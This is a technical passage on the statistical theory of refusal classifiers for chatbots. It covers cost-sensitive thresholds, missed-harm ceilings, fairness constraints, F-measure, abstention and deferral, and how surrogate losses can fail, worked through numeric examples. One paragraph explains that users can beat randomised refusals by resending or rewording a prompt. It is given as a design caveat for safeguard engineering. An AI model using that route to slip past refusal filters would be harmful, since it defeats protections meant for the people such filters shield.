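The theoretical threshold also requires the model's probabilities to be calibrated near $\alpha$. An overconfident model whose scores are twice the true log-odds ranks the prompts perfectly, but it gives a prompt with $\eta=0.2$ a score of $-2.77$, which implies a probability of 0.06. At the theoretical threshold of $-2.20$, the model complies with that prompt, and its total cost is 459. Any threshold between $-9.19$ and $-2.77$ reduces the total cost to 259.

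Kotłowski and Dembczyński therefore recommend tuning the threshold on separate validation data. If the true distribution were known, the tuned threshold could never be worse than the theoretical one for the same model. They show that tuning on $n$ validation examples adds a penalty of order $\sqrt{\log n/n}$, which vanishes as $n$ grows. However, the constants in the proof are too large for the bound to be useful at ordinary sample sizes. For plain accuracy and 95% confidence, the penalty term is above 1 with 10,000 examples and still about 0.13 with a million.

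### A ceiling on the missed-harm rate

Sometimes nobody can name a cost ratio, but a rule allows the model to miss at most 10% of harmful requests. The task is then to minimize needless refusals within that limit. Statisticians call this Neyman–Pearson classification.

The example contains 201 harmful requests, so the ceiling allows 20.1 misses. Refusing only the prompts with $\eta$ of 0.95 or 0.6 misses 46, which is too many. Refusing the prompts with $\eta=0.2$ as well misses 6, which is fewer than the ceiling allows. The best rule lies in between. It refuses each prompt with $\eta=0.2$ with probability $q$, where

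$$6+40(1-q)=20.1,$$

so $q\approx 0.65$. It makes $45+160q\approx 149$ needless refusals, while the best rule without randomisation makes 205.

A Lagrange multiplier $\mu$ replaces the ceiling with a weight on missed harms, so the goal is to minimise needless refusals plus $\mu$ times missed harms. For a fixed $\mu$ this is the cost-sensitive problem again, with a threshold of $1/(1+\mu)$. At $\mu=4$ the threshold is exactly 0.2, and the total is 229 whether the model refuses the 200 prompts or complies with them. As $\mu$ rises past 4, the best rule goes from missing 46 harmful requests to missing 6. No weight makes 20.1 misses the only optimum, so a developer who trains with one class weight after another will see the missed-harm rate jump from 23% to 3%.

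The price is also the number of needless refusals it takes to prevent one more missed harm. It is four until the model refuses all prompts with $\eta=0.2$, then rises to 99 because the model must start refusing the 600 prompts with $\eta=0.01$.

| Ceiling on missed-harm rate | Missed harms | Needless refusals | Price of one missed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40.2 | 68 | 4 |
| 10% | 20.1 | 149 | 4 |
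| 5% | 10.1 | 189 | 4 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 600 | 99 |

A ceiling of 1% may sound only a little stricter than 5%, but here it means refusing three quarters of all benign requests.

In *Consistent Multiclass Algorithms for Complex Metrics and Constraints*, Narasimhan, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2022) prove more generally that, for continuous metrics and constraints, some mixture of finitely many deterministic rules is optimal, and each rule in the mixture solves a cost-sensitive problem. If $\eta(x)$ varies continuously across prompts, two rules are enough. Under the same condition, a single ceiling requires no mixture, because moving the threshold slightly changes the missed-harm rate slightly, so some threshold meets the ceiling exactly.

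Users can also get around randomised refusals by resending the same prompt. Three attempts produce at least one compliant response with probability $1-0.65^3\approx 0.73$. Deriving the random choice from the text of the prompt would prevent this, though a user could still reword the request.

Putting a surrogate into the constraint itself, instead of using thresholds, can give the wrong rule even with unlimited data. Suppose a developer replaces both error counts with hinge losses and requires the average hinge loss on harmful prompts to be at most 0.1. A missed harm with a score of $-1$ has a hinge loss of 2, so the 6 misses among the prompts with $\eta=0.01$ account for 12 of the 20.1 units allowed. Keeping within the remaining 8.1 units requires raising the score of the prompts with $\eta=0.2$ to 0.80, so the model refuses all of them and makes 205 needless refusals instead of 149. This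 rule meets the ceiling, because the hinge loss is an upper bound on the count of misses, but it isn't optimal. Narasimhan and colleagues note that earlier methods of this type have guarantees only for the relaxed problem.

A model trained with a consistent method can still exceed the ceiling when data is finite. Narasimhan and colleagues' definition requires only that violations larger than any fixed amount become improbable as the sample grows. With 201 harmful prompts in the validation set, a measured missed-harm rate of 10% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. A developer who tunes the threshold to hit a 10% ceiling exactly should expect the true rate to be above it about half the time, so a strict limit needs a safety margin.

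### Equal error rates across groups

A developer may also want the missed-harm rate to be the same for two groups of users, such as those writing prompts in different languages. Song and colleagues analyse this requirement for general classifiers under the name *equal opportunity*. They also analyse *demographic parity*, under which the model would refuse the same share of prompts from each group. Applying either requirement to refusals is an inference, but a direct one, because a refusal corresponds to the positive decision in their setting.

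They minimise $L-\lambda\bar L$, where $L$ is the surrogate for errors, $\bar L$ is a surrogate for the group difference and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Let $\bar\eta(x)$ be the probability that prompt $x$ comes from group 1. For demographic parity the best rule refuses when

$$\eta(x)>\alpha+\lambda\big(\bar\eta(x)-\bar\alpha\big),$$

where $\bar\alpha$ is a constant such as the overall share of group 1. As before, let $a$ and $b$ be the slopes of $L$ at zero on harmful and benign prompts, and let $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ be the slopes of $\bar L$ at zero on prompts from group 1 and from the other group. If the combined loss is strictly convex in the score and has a finite minimum, it is Fisher consistent for this rule exactly when

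$$\alpha a+(1-\alpha)b=\lambda\big[\bar\alpha\bar a+(1-\bar\alpha)\bar b\big],$$

$$a-b=\bar a-\bar b<0.$$

When $\lambda=0$, the upper equation is Scott's. The lower line is new and puts the two surrogates in the same units. Without it, two losses that are each consistent alone can be inconsistent when combined. For example, if both sides of the upper equation are zero and a developer doubles $\bar L$, training finds the best rule for $2\lambda$ instead of $\lambda$.

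The combined loss may also have no minimum. Song and colleagues add a group term that is linear in the score to the logistic loss, and the linear term can outweigh the logistic loss at extreme scores. To prevent this, $\eta-\lambda(\bar\eta-\bar\alpha)$ must stay between 0 and 1 for every prompt. If a prompt with $\eta=0.01$ is 20 percentage points more likely than average to come from group 1, $\lambda$ can be at most 0.05. Much of a chatbot's traffic is plainly benign, so this limit could keep $\lambda$ too small for the group term to have much effect.

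They tested the method on 150,000 consumer credit records, of which 6.7% were serious delinquencies. The protected group was borrowers under 25, and a missed default cost four times as much as a needless rejection. An unweighted support vector machine, which minimises the hinge loss, missed every default. With cost weights it missed 63.6% of them, at an average cost of 0.0401. Missing every default costs at least $0.8\cdot 0.067\approx 0.053$, so the weights reduced the cost by at least a quarter. Adding the group term at $\lambda=0.9$ reduced the difference in detection rates between the age groups from 12.7 percentage points to 0.15, and the cost stayed almost the same, at 0.0399. At $\lambda=2$ the difference was 48.9 points.

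The 0.15 is less precise than it looks. By the proportions they report, only about 217 of the defaulters were under 25, so one borrower changes that group's detection rate by almost half a percentage point. They also chose $\lambda=0.9$ using the same held-out predictions on which they report the result. The large reduction is credible, but a new sample would probably show a difference of a few points.

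### Metrics that are not averages

The cost of an error has so far been fixed in advance. For some metrics it depends on the model's other decisions. An example is the F-measure,

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

where $TP$ is the share of prompts that are harmful and refused, $FP$ the share of needless refusals and $FN$ the share of missed harms. It is the harmonic mean of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the share of refusals that are justified. No loss on single prompts averages to $F_1$, because $FP$ and $FN$ appear in the denominator.

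Even so, the best rule is still a threshold on $\eta$. Kotłowski and Dembczyński consider all metrics that are ratios of linear functions of $FP$ and $FN$ and that never improve when errors increase. For $F_1$, their formula puts the threshold at half the best achievable value of $F_1$. For $F_2$, a variant that gives more weight to missed harms, it is a fifth of the best achievable $F_2$. The formula gives these results in the example:

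| Metric | Refuse if $\eta$ exceeds | Needless refusals | Missed harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal accuracy | 0.5 | 45 | 46 |
| $F_1$ | 0.387 | 45 | 46 |
| Mean of the two classes' accuracies | 0.201 | 45 | 46 |
| $F_2$ | 0.162 | 205 | 6 |
| Total cost at 9 to 1 | 0.1 | 205 | 6 |

The $F_1$ threshold depends on the best value of $F_1$, which nobody knows beforehand, so the plug-in method tries different thresholds on validation data. Its regret bound is the bound for unequal costs multiplied by a constant. For $F_1$, the constant is 2 divided by the share of harmful prompts, or about 10 in the example. If only 1% of prompts were harmful, it would be 200, and guaranteeing an $F_1$ within 0.1 of the best would require an excess logistic loss below 0.0000005 nats. The bound can hold with equality for some metrics and distributions, so a better proof would not remove the difficulty in general.

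Another approach solves a series of cost-sensitive problems. To test whether $F_1$ can reach a value $v$, it maximises $2\,TP-v(2\,TP+FP+FN)$, which is an average over prompts. Refusing a prompt adds $2\eta-v$ to it, so the best rule refuses when $\eta>v/2$. In the example, $v=0.75$ gives a threshold of 0.375 and a rule with $F_1=0.773$, so 0.75 is achievable. Trying $v=0.875$ gives the same rule, so 0.875 is not achievable. Each step halves the interval that contains the best value.

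Narasimhan and colleagues show that this bisection gets within $\epsilon$ of the optimum, plus an error from the cost-sensitive learner, after a number of steps proportional to $\log(1/\epsilon)$. For smooth convex losses that are not ratios, a different algorithm needs on the order of $1/\epsilon$ steps. The steps take little compute if they only move the threshold on one estimate of $\eta$, and a lot if each one trains a new model.

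With more than two decisions, searching for thresholds becomes impractical because the number of costs grows with the square of the number of classes. *Consistent Classification Algorithms for Multi-class Non-Decomposable Performance Metrics* (Ramaswamy, Narasimhan and Agarwal, 2018) shows how to avoid the search. If $\eta$ varies continuously, the gradient of the metric at the best rule gives the right costs, and the paper's algorithm approaches these costs by recomputing the gradient at each step.

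### Why direct surrogates for the F-measure can fail

In 2005, Joachims proposed building the F-measure into the training loss. His structured support vector machine gives a score to each complete labelling of a batch of prompts. The loss is the maximum, over all labellings, of $(1 - F_1)$ plus the amount by which the labelling's score exceeds the true labelling's score. Bao and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Maximization of Linear-fractional Utility in Binary Classification*, report that Dembczyński and colleagues proved this surrogate inconsistent in 2013.

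A batch of two independent prompts with the same $\eta$ illustrates the failure. Set $F_1$ to 1 when neither prompt is harmful and the model refuses neither. The expected $F_1$ is $\frac43\eta-\frac13\eta^2$ for refusing both and $(1-\eta)^2$ for refusing neither, and refusing just one is never best. Refusing both is better at $\eta=0.4$ (0.48 versus 0.36), but refusing neither is better at $\eta=0.3$ (0.49 versus 0.37).

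Suppose both prompts get the score $s$. The expected structured loss over the possible labels has slope $(1-\eta)^2-2\eta$ just to the left of $s=0$ and $2(1-\eta)^2-2\eta^2$ just to the right. For $\eta=0.4$ the slopes are $-0.44$ and $0.40$, and for $\eta=0.3$ they are $-0.11$ and $0.80$, so the best score is zero in both cases. But the two cases require opposite decisions, so whichever decision a score of zero stands for, it is wrong in one of them. The cause is a corner in the loss at zero, as with the inconsistent convex losses for refusal accuracy.

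Direct surrogates can also be consistent. Bao and Sugiyama replace the counts in the numerator and denominator of $F_1$ with a convex loss, so that the result is never larger than the true $F_1$. They prove that maximising it is consistent if the loss is at most $\tau$ times as steep just right of zero as just left of it, and if the best surrogate value is at least $2\tau/(1-\tau)$. The first condition requires a corner at zero, which makes a convex loss inconsistent for refusal accuracy. The two conditions together are sufficient, but whether the corner is necessary remains open.

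The requirement on the best surrogate value depends on the data. Bao and Sugiyama's experiments use $\tau=0.33$, which requires a value of about 0.985 and therefore an almost perfect classifier. In the refusal example, $F_1$ cannot exceed 0.773, so the guarantee would need a $\tau$ below 0.28.

Their experiments compared linear models on standard datasets, with 50 trials for each method. On a diabetes dataset, the direct method reached an average $F_1$ of 0.834 and the plug-in method 0.820. On the Adult census dataset, the plug-in method reached 0.681 and the better of two direct variants 0.660. The direct method's advantage was clearest with very small samples, where $\eta$ is hard to estimate. Since a threshold is easy to tune, the plug-in method seems the better default for a refusal classifier with plenty of labelled prompts.

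### Does it help to train on the worst cases?

Safety teams often care more about the worst outcomes than about the average. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss over a chosen fraction of cases, those with the highest losses. Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the highest expected loss among all distributions close to the observed one. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (Holland, 2024) collects earlier results and adds new ones showing that such criteria often make no difference when the loss just counts errors.

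The distribution of a 0-1 loss depends only on the error rate $e$. The CVaR over the worst 10% of cases is $\min(1,e/0.1)$, which never decreases as $e$ rises. The rule with the lowest error rate therefore also minimizes CVaR. But a rule that minimizes CVaR may not have the lowest error rate, because every rule with an error rate above 10% has a CVaR of 1.

This equivalence doesn't hold for surrogates. Suppose a developer minimises the average logistic loss over the worst 0.5% of the 1,000 prompts. If every score is zero, every loss is $\log 2$. Moving the score of any type of prompt away from zero increases the loss for one of its labels, and each label of each type makes up at least 0.5% of the population. The worst-case average therefore rises, so zero is the best score for every prompt. The model complies with everything and misses all 201 harmful requests, although the same criterion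 applied to the error count would have allowed the most accurate rule.

When missed harms and needless refusals have unequal losses, the loss takes three values instead of two, so a worst-case criterion can change which rule is best even without a surrogate. The rule with the lowest total loss, 259, has an average loss of 5.8 on its worst 1% of prompts, which are 6 missed harms with a loss of 9 each and 4 needless refusals with a loss of 1 each. Refusing every prompt lowers that average to 1 but raises the total loss to 799.

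## What if the model can do more than refuse or comply?

A chatbot that is unsure about a request can also give a limited answer, such as safety advice without technical detail, or pass the request to a human reviewer. Surrogate theory covers these options. As with the choice between refusing and complying, applying the theory to refusals is an inference. It also requires a system that computes scores, such as a classifier that routes prompts before the chatbot answers.

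### When to hand a request over

Suppose a wrong decision has a loss of 1 and a human review has a loss of $c$, whatever the label. Refusing is wrong with probability $1-\eta$ and complying with probability $\eta$, so the policy with the lowest expected loss is to refuse if $\eta>1-c$, comply if $\eta<c$, and otherwise ask for a review. This is Chow's rule, from 1970. *Consistent Algorithms for Multiclass Classification with a Reject Option* (Ramaswamy, Tewari and Agarwal, 2015) extends it to any number of labels. The extended rule chooses the most probable label if its probability is at least $1-c$ and abstains otherwise.

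With $c=0.25$, the best rule for the 1,000 prompts in the running example sends the 100 with $\eta=0.6$ to a reviewer, which lowers the total cost from 91 to $5+25+40+6=76$. When there are two labels, a review that costs one half or more never lowers the expected cost, because the better of the two decisions is wrong at most half the time.

The rule depends only on which side of $c$ and $1-c$ the probability lies, so a surrogate need not estimate $\eta$ exactly, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. The logistic loss does estimate it, and two thresholds at $\pm\log 3\approx\pm1.10$ give the right decisions for $c=0.25$. The hinge loss fails because its best score is 1 for both $\eta=0.95$ and $\eta=0.6$. Bartlett and Wegkamp repaired it in 2008 by adding a bend at zero. For $c=0.25$ their loss is

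$$\varphi(s)=\begin{cases}1-3s & \text{if } s\le 0,\\ 1-s & \text{if } 0<s<1,\\ 0 & \text{if } s\ge 1.\end{cases}$$

The best score is now 0 when $\eta$ is between 0.25 and 0.75, and $+1$ or $-1$ outside that range, so a score between $-\frac12$ and $\frac12$ can mean "review". The corner at zero creates this third option, although it would be a flaw if the metric were refusal accuracy.

Sometimes the model has already written its answer and the decision is whether to release it. Mohri, Andor and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Reject with a Fixed Predictor*, train a second model for this purpose on outputs that annotators have marked as acceptable ($a=1$) or not ($a=-1$). If withholding an output costs $c$, the best rule releases it when its probability of being acceptable exceeds $1-c$. The surrogate for a release score $r$ is

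$$e^{\frac{\alpha}{2}(r-a)}+c\,e^{-\beta r}.$$

As with unequal costs, the expected slope at zero has to vanish exactly at the threshold. This requires

$$\frac{2\beta c}{\alpha}=c\,e^{\alpha/2}+(1-c)\,e^{-\alpha/2}.$$

For $c=0.1$ and $\alpha=2$, the right $\beta$ is about 6.03. A developer who set $\alpha=\beta=1$ would get a system that withholds everything, because the slope at zero would be positive even for outputs certain to be acceptable. Mohri and colleagues tested the method on a task in which a model edits a sentence so that it makes sense outside its passage. With 2,000 hand-labelled examples, the method improved coverage (the share of outputs released) by about 25% over the baselines when halving the error rate. Using it to screen for harm would require labels for harmlessness instead of acceptability.

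### The cost of a limited answer

The loss from a review is about the same whoever sent the prompt, but a limited answer may slightly help someone with bad intentions and slightly frustrate everyone else. Suppose the losses are as follows, with a missed harm still nine times as bad as a needless refusal.

| True label | Refuse | Limited answer | Full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0 | 1 | 9 |
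| Benign | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |

A table like this is called a *loss matrix*. The expected loss is $1-\eta$ for refusing, $0.3+0.7\eta$ for the limited answer and $9\eta$ for complying, so the limited answer has the lowest expected loss when $\eta$ is between about 0.04 and 0.41. In the running example, it replaces refusal for the 200 prompts with $\eta=0.2$, which reduces the total loss from 259 to 187. One score is still enough, because with two labels $\eta$ determines the expected loss of every response.

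### Three labels and no majority

More labels make the problem harder. Suppose annotators mark the best response to each prompt, and for one prompt they choose refusal with probability 0.40, a limited answer with probability 0.35 and a full answer with probability 0.25. If every mismatch has a loss of 1, refusing gives the lowest error rate, 0.60.

Softmax cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification with neural networks, turns three scores $u_1,u_2,u_3$ into probabilities $q_i=e^{u_i}/\sum_j e^{u_j}$ and charges $-\log q_y$ when the label is $y$. Its expected value is

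$$-\sum_i p_i\log q_i=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i+\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if $q=p$ and positive otherwise. The best scores are therefore $\log p_i$ plus a constant, and the most probable label has the highest score. For this prompt, a model with $q=(0.375,0.375,0.25)$ has an excess loss of only 0.0017 nats, but it may pick the limited answer because its top two labels are tied.

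The multiclass hinge loss of Crammer and Singer (2001) looks just as sensible. It asks the score of the right label to exceed every other score by at least 1:

$$L(y,u)=\max\Big(0,\ 1+\max_{j\neq y}u_j-u_y\Big).$$

Suppose the top-scoring response leads the runner-up by $d$ and is right with probability $p$. The loss is at least $1-d$ when it is right and at least $1+d$ when it is wrong, so the expected loss is at least $1+(1-2p)d$. If every response has a probability below 1/2 of being right, then $1-2p$ is positive and any lead raises the expected loss above 1. For the prompt above, the scores $(1,0,0)$ give $0.6\cdot 2=1.2$. A tie for first place with the third score lower also gives an expected loss above 1, while three equal scores give 1, so equal scores are the only minimum. Equal scores also minimize the expected loss for a prompt with probabilities 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40, but there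 the best response is a full answer instead, so no tie-breaking rule picks the best response for both prompts.

The failure depends on no label having a majority, as *A Hybrid Loss for Multiclass and Structured Prediction* (2014) notes for the standard multiclass hinge. *Weston-Watkins Hinge Loss and Ordered Partitions* (2020) recalls Zhang's result that the Crammer–Singer loss is consistent if some label always has a probability above one half. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed that if a lead of at most $\frac12$ is treated as "hand over to a human", the loss is consistent for abstaining with a penalty of $\frac12$, and the excess penalty is at most the excess surrogate loss. The loss is therefore inconsistent for choosing among the three original responses, but consistent when handing over is added as a fourth. For the prompt with no majority, handing over has a penalty of 0.5 and refusing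 has a penalty of 0.6, so the tie leads to the right decision.

Other constructions work without abstention. The hinge loss of Lee, Lin and Wahba, which Ramaswamy and Agarwal list as calibrated, requires the scores to sum to zero and penalises high scores for wrong labels. With three labels it is $\sum_{k\neq y}\max(0,u_k+\frac12)$. Equal scores now give a loss of 1, while $(1,-\frac12,-\frac12)$ gives an expected loss of $0.6\cdot 1.5=0.9$, so minimising the loss leads to a refusal. Zhong shows that the function inside a multiclass loss also matters. Losses that add up a penalty for each wrong label have bounds on the excess error with the exponential function or the squared hinge, but the result for the ordinary hinge is negative.

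### Calibration for any loss matrix

Let $p$ be the vector of label probabilities for a prompt, and let a *link* $g$ turn the score vector $u$ into a response. A surrogate and its link are calibrated for a loss matrix if, for every $p$,

$$\inf_{u:\ g(u)\text{ not optimal for }p}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\,L(y,u)\;>\;\inf_{u}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\,L(y,u).$$

This is the condition $H^->H$ from the two-way case, and with finitely many labels and responses it is again equivalent to consistency.

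Changing the loss matrix can change the best response even when the probabilities stay the same. Suppose the loss is the distance between the chosen response and the label on the scale refuse, limited, full, so a full answer has a loss of 2 when annotators wanted a refusal. If the labels have probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the expected losses are 0.85 for refusing, 0.65 for a limited answer and 1.15 for a full one. The limited answer is now best, although refusal is the most probable label. A model trained with softmax cross-entropy doesn't need retraining to handle this, because the system can recover the probabilities $p$ from its scores and compute the expected loss of each response.

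Estimating all of $p$ for $n$ labels takes $n-1$ free scores, often more than necessary. Ramaswamy and Agarwal define the *convex calibration dimension* of a loss matrix as the smallest number of scores for which a calibrated convex surrogate exists. For plain accuracy it is $n-1$, so three responses need two scores. For the distance-based loss it is 1. Abstaining with a loss of $\frac12$ needs at most about $\log_2 n$ scores, or 10 instead of 1,023 for 1,024 labels. Some losses for ranking $r$ documents need a number of scores that grows at least as fast as $r^2$, so a convex surrogate with one relevance score per document cannot be consistent for them.

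A single score can handle the distance-based loss because the responses lie on a line. As the label probabilities shift from refusal towards a full answer, the best response changes from refusing to a limited answer, then to a full one. Under plain accuracy, the best response can jump straight from refusing to a full answer, as when the probabilities go from 51% "refuse" and 49% "full" to the reverse. No ordering of the three responses avoids such jumps.

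### An easier test: indirect elicitation

Calibration is hard to check because it concerns every score vector whose loss comes close to the minimum. *Indirect elicitation* is a simpler condition that concerns only the exact minimisers. It requires that all the probability vectors $p$ for which a given score vector $u$ is optimal share at least one best response. The Crammer–Singer loss fails this test for plain accuracy, since equal scores are optimal for both $(0.40,0.35,0.25)$ and $(0.25,0.35,0.40)$, which have different best responses.

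Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Waggoner (2021) prove in *Unifying Lower Bounds on Prediction Dimension of Consistent Convex Surrogates* that every consistent surrogate that attains its minimum must pass this test. As with two labels, if some $u$ is optimal for $p$ but the link maps it to a wrong response, a single prompt with probabilities $p$ is a counterexample to consistency.

Passing is also sufficient for piecewise linear losses such as the hinge. *Consistency Conditions for Differentiable Surrogate Losses* (Khurana, Kimpara and colleagues, 2025) shows that it is not sufficient in general. The paper's simplest example adds $|s|$ to the squared loss, for a review cost of 0.25. The best score is exactly 0 when $\eta$ is between 0.25 and 0.75, so the loss passes the test if 0 means "review". But at $\eta=0.6$, a score of 0.01 leads to a refusal even though its excess loss is only 0.006. Widening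 the review range around zero doesn't help, because the best score at $\eta=0.76$ is 0.02 and should lead to a refusal. Bartlett and Wegkamp's loss avoids the problem because its best scores jump from 0 to 1, which leaves room for a threshold.

Khurana and colleagues prove that, for a single score, a convex loss that passes the test is calibrated if it is differentiable and, for each label, the set of loss-minimising scores is non-empty and bounded. The logistic loss doesn't meet this condition because no score minimises it when the label is certain, but older results cover that case. Khurana and colleagues also use the theorem to construct a smooth single-score loss for the distance-based cost.

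With two or more scores the test can mislead even for very well-behaved losses. Read the three labels of Khurana and colleagues' counterexample as dangerous, borderline and benign, and suppose that refusing always costs 1 while complying costs 2, 1 or 0. Complying is then better whenever "benign" is more probable than "dangerous". The surrogate has two scores and a quadratic loss for each label:

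$$\begin{aligned}
L(\text{dangerous},u)&=u_1^2+u_1+u_2^2+2u_2,\\
L(\text{borderline},u)&=2u_1^2+u_1+2u_2^2+2u_2,\\
L(\text{benign},u)&=3u_1^2-u_1+u_2^2-2u_2.
\end{aligned}$$

The scores $(0,0)$ are optimal exactly when "benign" has probability $\frac12$. Complying is a best response in all of these cases, so the surrogate passes the test. With probabilities $(0.51,0,0.49)$, refusing is best and the optimal scores are about $(-0.005,-0.020)$, so the link must map these scores to refusal. With probabilities $(0.25,0.25,0.5)$, the same scores have an excess surrogate loss below 0.0006, yet refusing is 0.25 worse than complying on the safety metric. As 0.51 is replaced with values closer to one half, the excess surrogate loss approaches zero while the difference on the safety metric stays at 0.25.

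The problem arises at the probabilities $(\frac12,0,\frac12)$, where refusing and complying tie, because they share the optimal scores $(0,0)$ with cases in which only complying is best. *Strong indirect elicitation* rules this out by requiring all probability vectors that share an optimal $u$ to have exactly the same set of best responses. Khurana and colleagues prove that, under the same assumption, this condition implies calibration for convex differentiable losses with any number of scores. It is also necessary for calibration if the loss for each label is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as much as some fixed quadratic.

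### Two plausible surrogates that fail

In *learning to defer*, a router sends each input to the expert, a human or automated reviewer, with the lowest expected cost. A standard surrogate is a softmax cross-entropy that gives expert $j$, with cost $c_j$, the weight $C_0-c_j$, where $C_0$ is an upper bound on the costs. The softmax probabilities that minimize the expected loss are proportional to the average weights, so the expert with the lowest expected cost gets the highest score.

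Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, add a second decision: whether to buy extra information for the chosen expert. In a safety setting this could be the user's earlier conversations. An obvious surrogate multiplies a smooth loss for the choice of expert by a smooth loss for the choice of advice, and it is inconsistent. Suppose the expected costs are:

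| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Expert 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The right choice is expert 1 without advice. With exponential losses, an expert with costs $u$ and $v$ contributes

$$\min_t\,\big(u\,e^{-t}+v\,e^{t}\big)=2\sqrt{uv}$$

once the advice score $t$ is optimal. That is 0.60 for expert 1 and 0.40 for expert 2, so the router picks expert 2 and pays twice as much as necessary. Expert 1's advice score correctly rules out the advice, but its price still enters the comparison. Logistic losses give 0.325 and 0.277, and the same mistake.

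One consistent alternative scores all four combinations of expert and advice in a single softmax. Montreuil and colleagues propose another, which predicts each combination's error probability twice, once for cases where a fixed reference expert is right and once for cases where it is wrong, and then averages the two predictions. In a fact-checking experiment with four random seeds, its mean cost was 0.576, only slightly lower than the single softmax's 0.584.

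The other failure affects a test of whether a classifier still works on new data. Developers train a second model to agree with the classifier on the original data and disagree with it on the new data. The largest achievable difference between the two disagreement rates helps bound the classifier's error on the new data. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that two existing surrogates for this difference are inconsistent when there are more than two classes.

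The slopes at a tie explain why. If an input is $\rho$ times as common in the original data as in the new data, the critic should disagree there when $\rho<1$. Rosenfeld and Garg's 2023 surrogate uses cross-entropy to reward agreement and a logistic term to reward disagreement. With three classes and all scores equal, raising the score of the classifier's label reduces the cross-entropy at a rate of $\frac23$ and increases the logistic term at a rate of $\frac12$. The critic that minimizes the surrogate therefore agrees whenever $\frac23\rho>\frac12$, or $\rho>\frac34$, which is wrong for $\rho$ between $\frac34$ and 1. With two classes, both rates are $\frac12$ and the error disappears. As with the surrogates for equal error rates across groups, the two losses are on different scales. Marchant and colleagues designed a disagreement loss to match the cross-entropy, and with it they found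 a larger difference than with the existing surrogates in almost 80% of their test scenarios.

### Decisions over several rounds

A chatbot may also ask a clarifying question and decide whether to refuse after the reply. The closest theory comes from medicine, where a *dynamic treatment regime* chooses a treatment at each stage based on the patient's history, to achieve the best expected outcome overall. *On Fisher Consistency of Surrogate Losses for Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Laha, Chapagain and colleagues, 2025) shows that many surrogates that are consistent for one stage are not consistent for two stages. The convenient surrogates here are concave because the outcome is maximised, but the paper proves that no smooth concave surrogate can be consistent if it treats the options symmetrically and depends only on differences between their scores.

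The example of experts and advice suggests what goes wrong. The first decision is right only if it compares the best values that later decisions can achieve, but a smooth surrogate may replace $\min(u,v)$ with something like $2\sqrt{uv}$, which also depends on options the system will never use. Laha and colleagues find that a product of non-negative one-stage surrogates is consistent if and only if each factor is consistent alone and, from the second stage on, the factors can take a wide enough range of values. Smooth functions can meet these conditions. With two options worth $v_1$ and $v_2$, the sigmoid weights $w=1/(1+e^{-s})$ and $1-w$ give a value of $wv_1+(1-w)v_2$, which approaches $\max(v_1,v_2)$ at extreme scores. The resulting optimization problem is non-concave, so Laha and colleagues use random restarts and small batches of data to avoid poor local solutions.

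Solving the stages from last to first avoids the impossibility result, because each stage is then an ordinary classification problem. But such methods either lose part of the sample along the way or depend on a model of how later stages would have turned out.

*Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (Liu, Regol and colleagues, 2026) proves consistency for a cascade, in which each stage answers or passes the input to a model that uses more compute. It weights the hinge loss of Lee, Lin and Wahba at each stage by the probability of stopping there. This works because the lowest expected hinge loss with $K$ classes is exactly $K/(K-1)$ times the lowest error rate. If the compute penalties are scaled by the same factor, comparing surrogate values at any stage is equivalent to comparing the true values of error plus compute penalty. The proof assumes that earlier stages'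 information adds nothing to the current stage's for predicting the label. This is plausible when a larger model rereads the same prompt, but less so in a conversation, where a user may reveal an intent in the first message and hide it in a later one.

The treatment theory allows the whole history to matter, but it fixes the number of stages and options in advance and assumes that the probability of each past decision is known. A developer could meet these conditions if the model asks one clarifying question and its choice of response is randomised and logged, but not in an open-ended chat.

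## Does the guarantee hold for limited models and reworded prompts?

The guarantees so far depend on being able to choose the best score for each prompt separately. This is possible only if the model can be any measurable function, as Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues point out in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022).

Two common situations remove that freedom. A model of limited capacity cannot change one prompt's score without changing others. And if users can reword a prompt, a safety team may want to count an error whenever any wording gets the wrong decision, so the loss on one prompt also depends on the scores of its rewordings. In both cases, minimizing a classification-calibrated loss can still lead to the wrong decision rule.

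### A linear classifier that gets 90 of 100 prompts wrong

Suppose a classifier reads a single feature $x$ of each prompt, such as the number of weapon-related words, and refuses when the score $f(x)=wx$ is positive, where $w$ is the only parameter that training can change. Of 100 invented prompts, 90 are short harmful requests with $x=1$ and 10 are long, benign history essays with $x=20$. If $w$ is positive, the classifier refuses every prompt and makes 10 errors, while if $w$ is zero or negative, it complies with every prompt and makes 90 errors.

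For a margin loss $\varphi$, the total loss is

$$F(w)=90\,\varphi(w)+10\,\varphi(-20w),$$

and its slope at $w=0$ is $90\,\varphi'(0)-200\,\varphi'(0)=-110\,\varphi'(0)$. A convex calibrated loss has $\varphi'(0)<0$, so this slope is positive. Since $F$ is convex, every positive $w$ has a higher total loss than $w=0$, and some negative $w$ has a lower one. Every convex calibrated loss therefore leads to 90 errors.

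| Loss | Best $w$ | Score of harmful prompts | Score of benign prompts | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | -0.060 | -0.06 | -1.20 | 90 |
| Exponential | -0.038 | -0.04 | -0.76 | 90 |
| Squared | -0.027 | -0.03 | -0.54 | 90 |
| Hinge | -0.050 | -0.05 | -1.00 | 90 |

The ten essays outweigh the ninety requests because a change in $w$ moves their scores 20 times as far. More data would not help, and neither would clearer labels, since $\eta$ is already 0 or 1 for every prompt. A model that could score the two types separately would make no errors with any of these losses.

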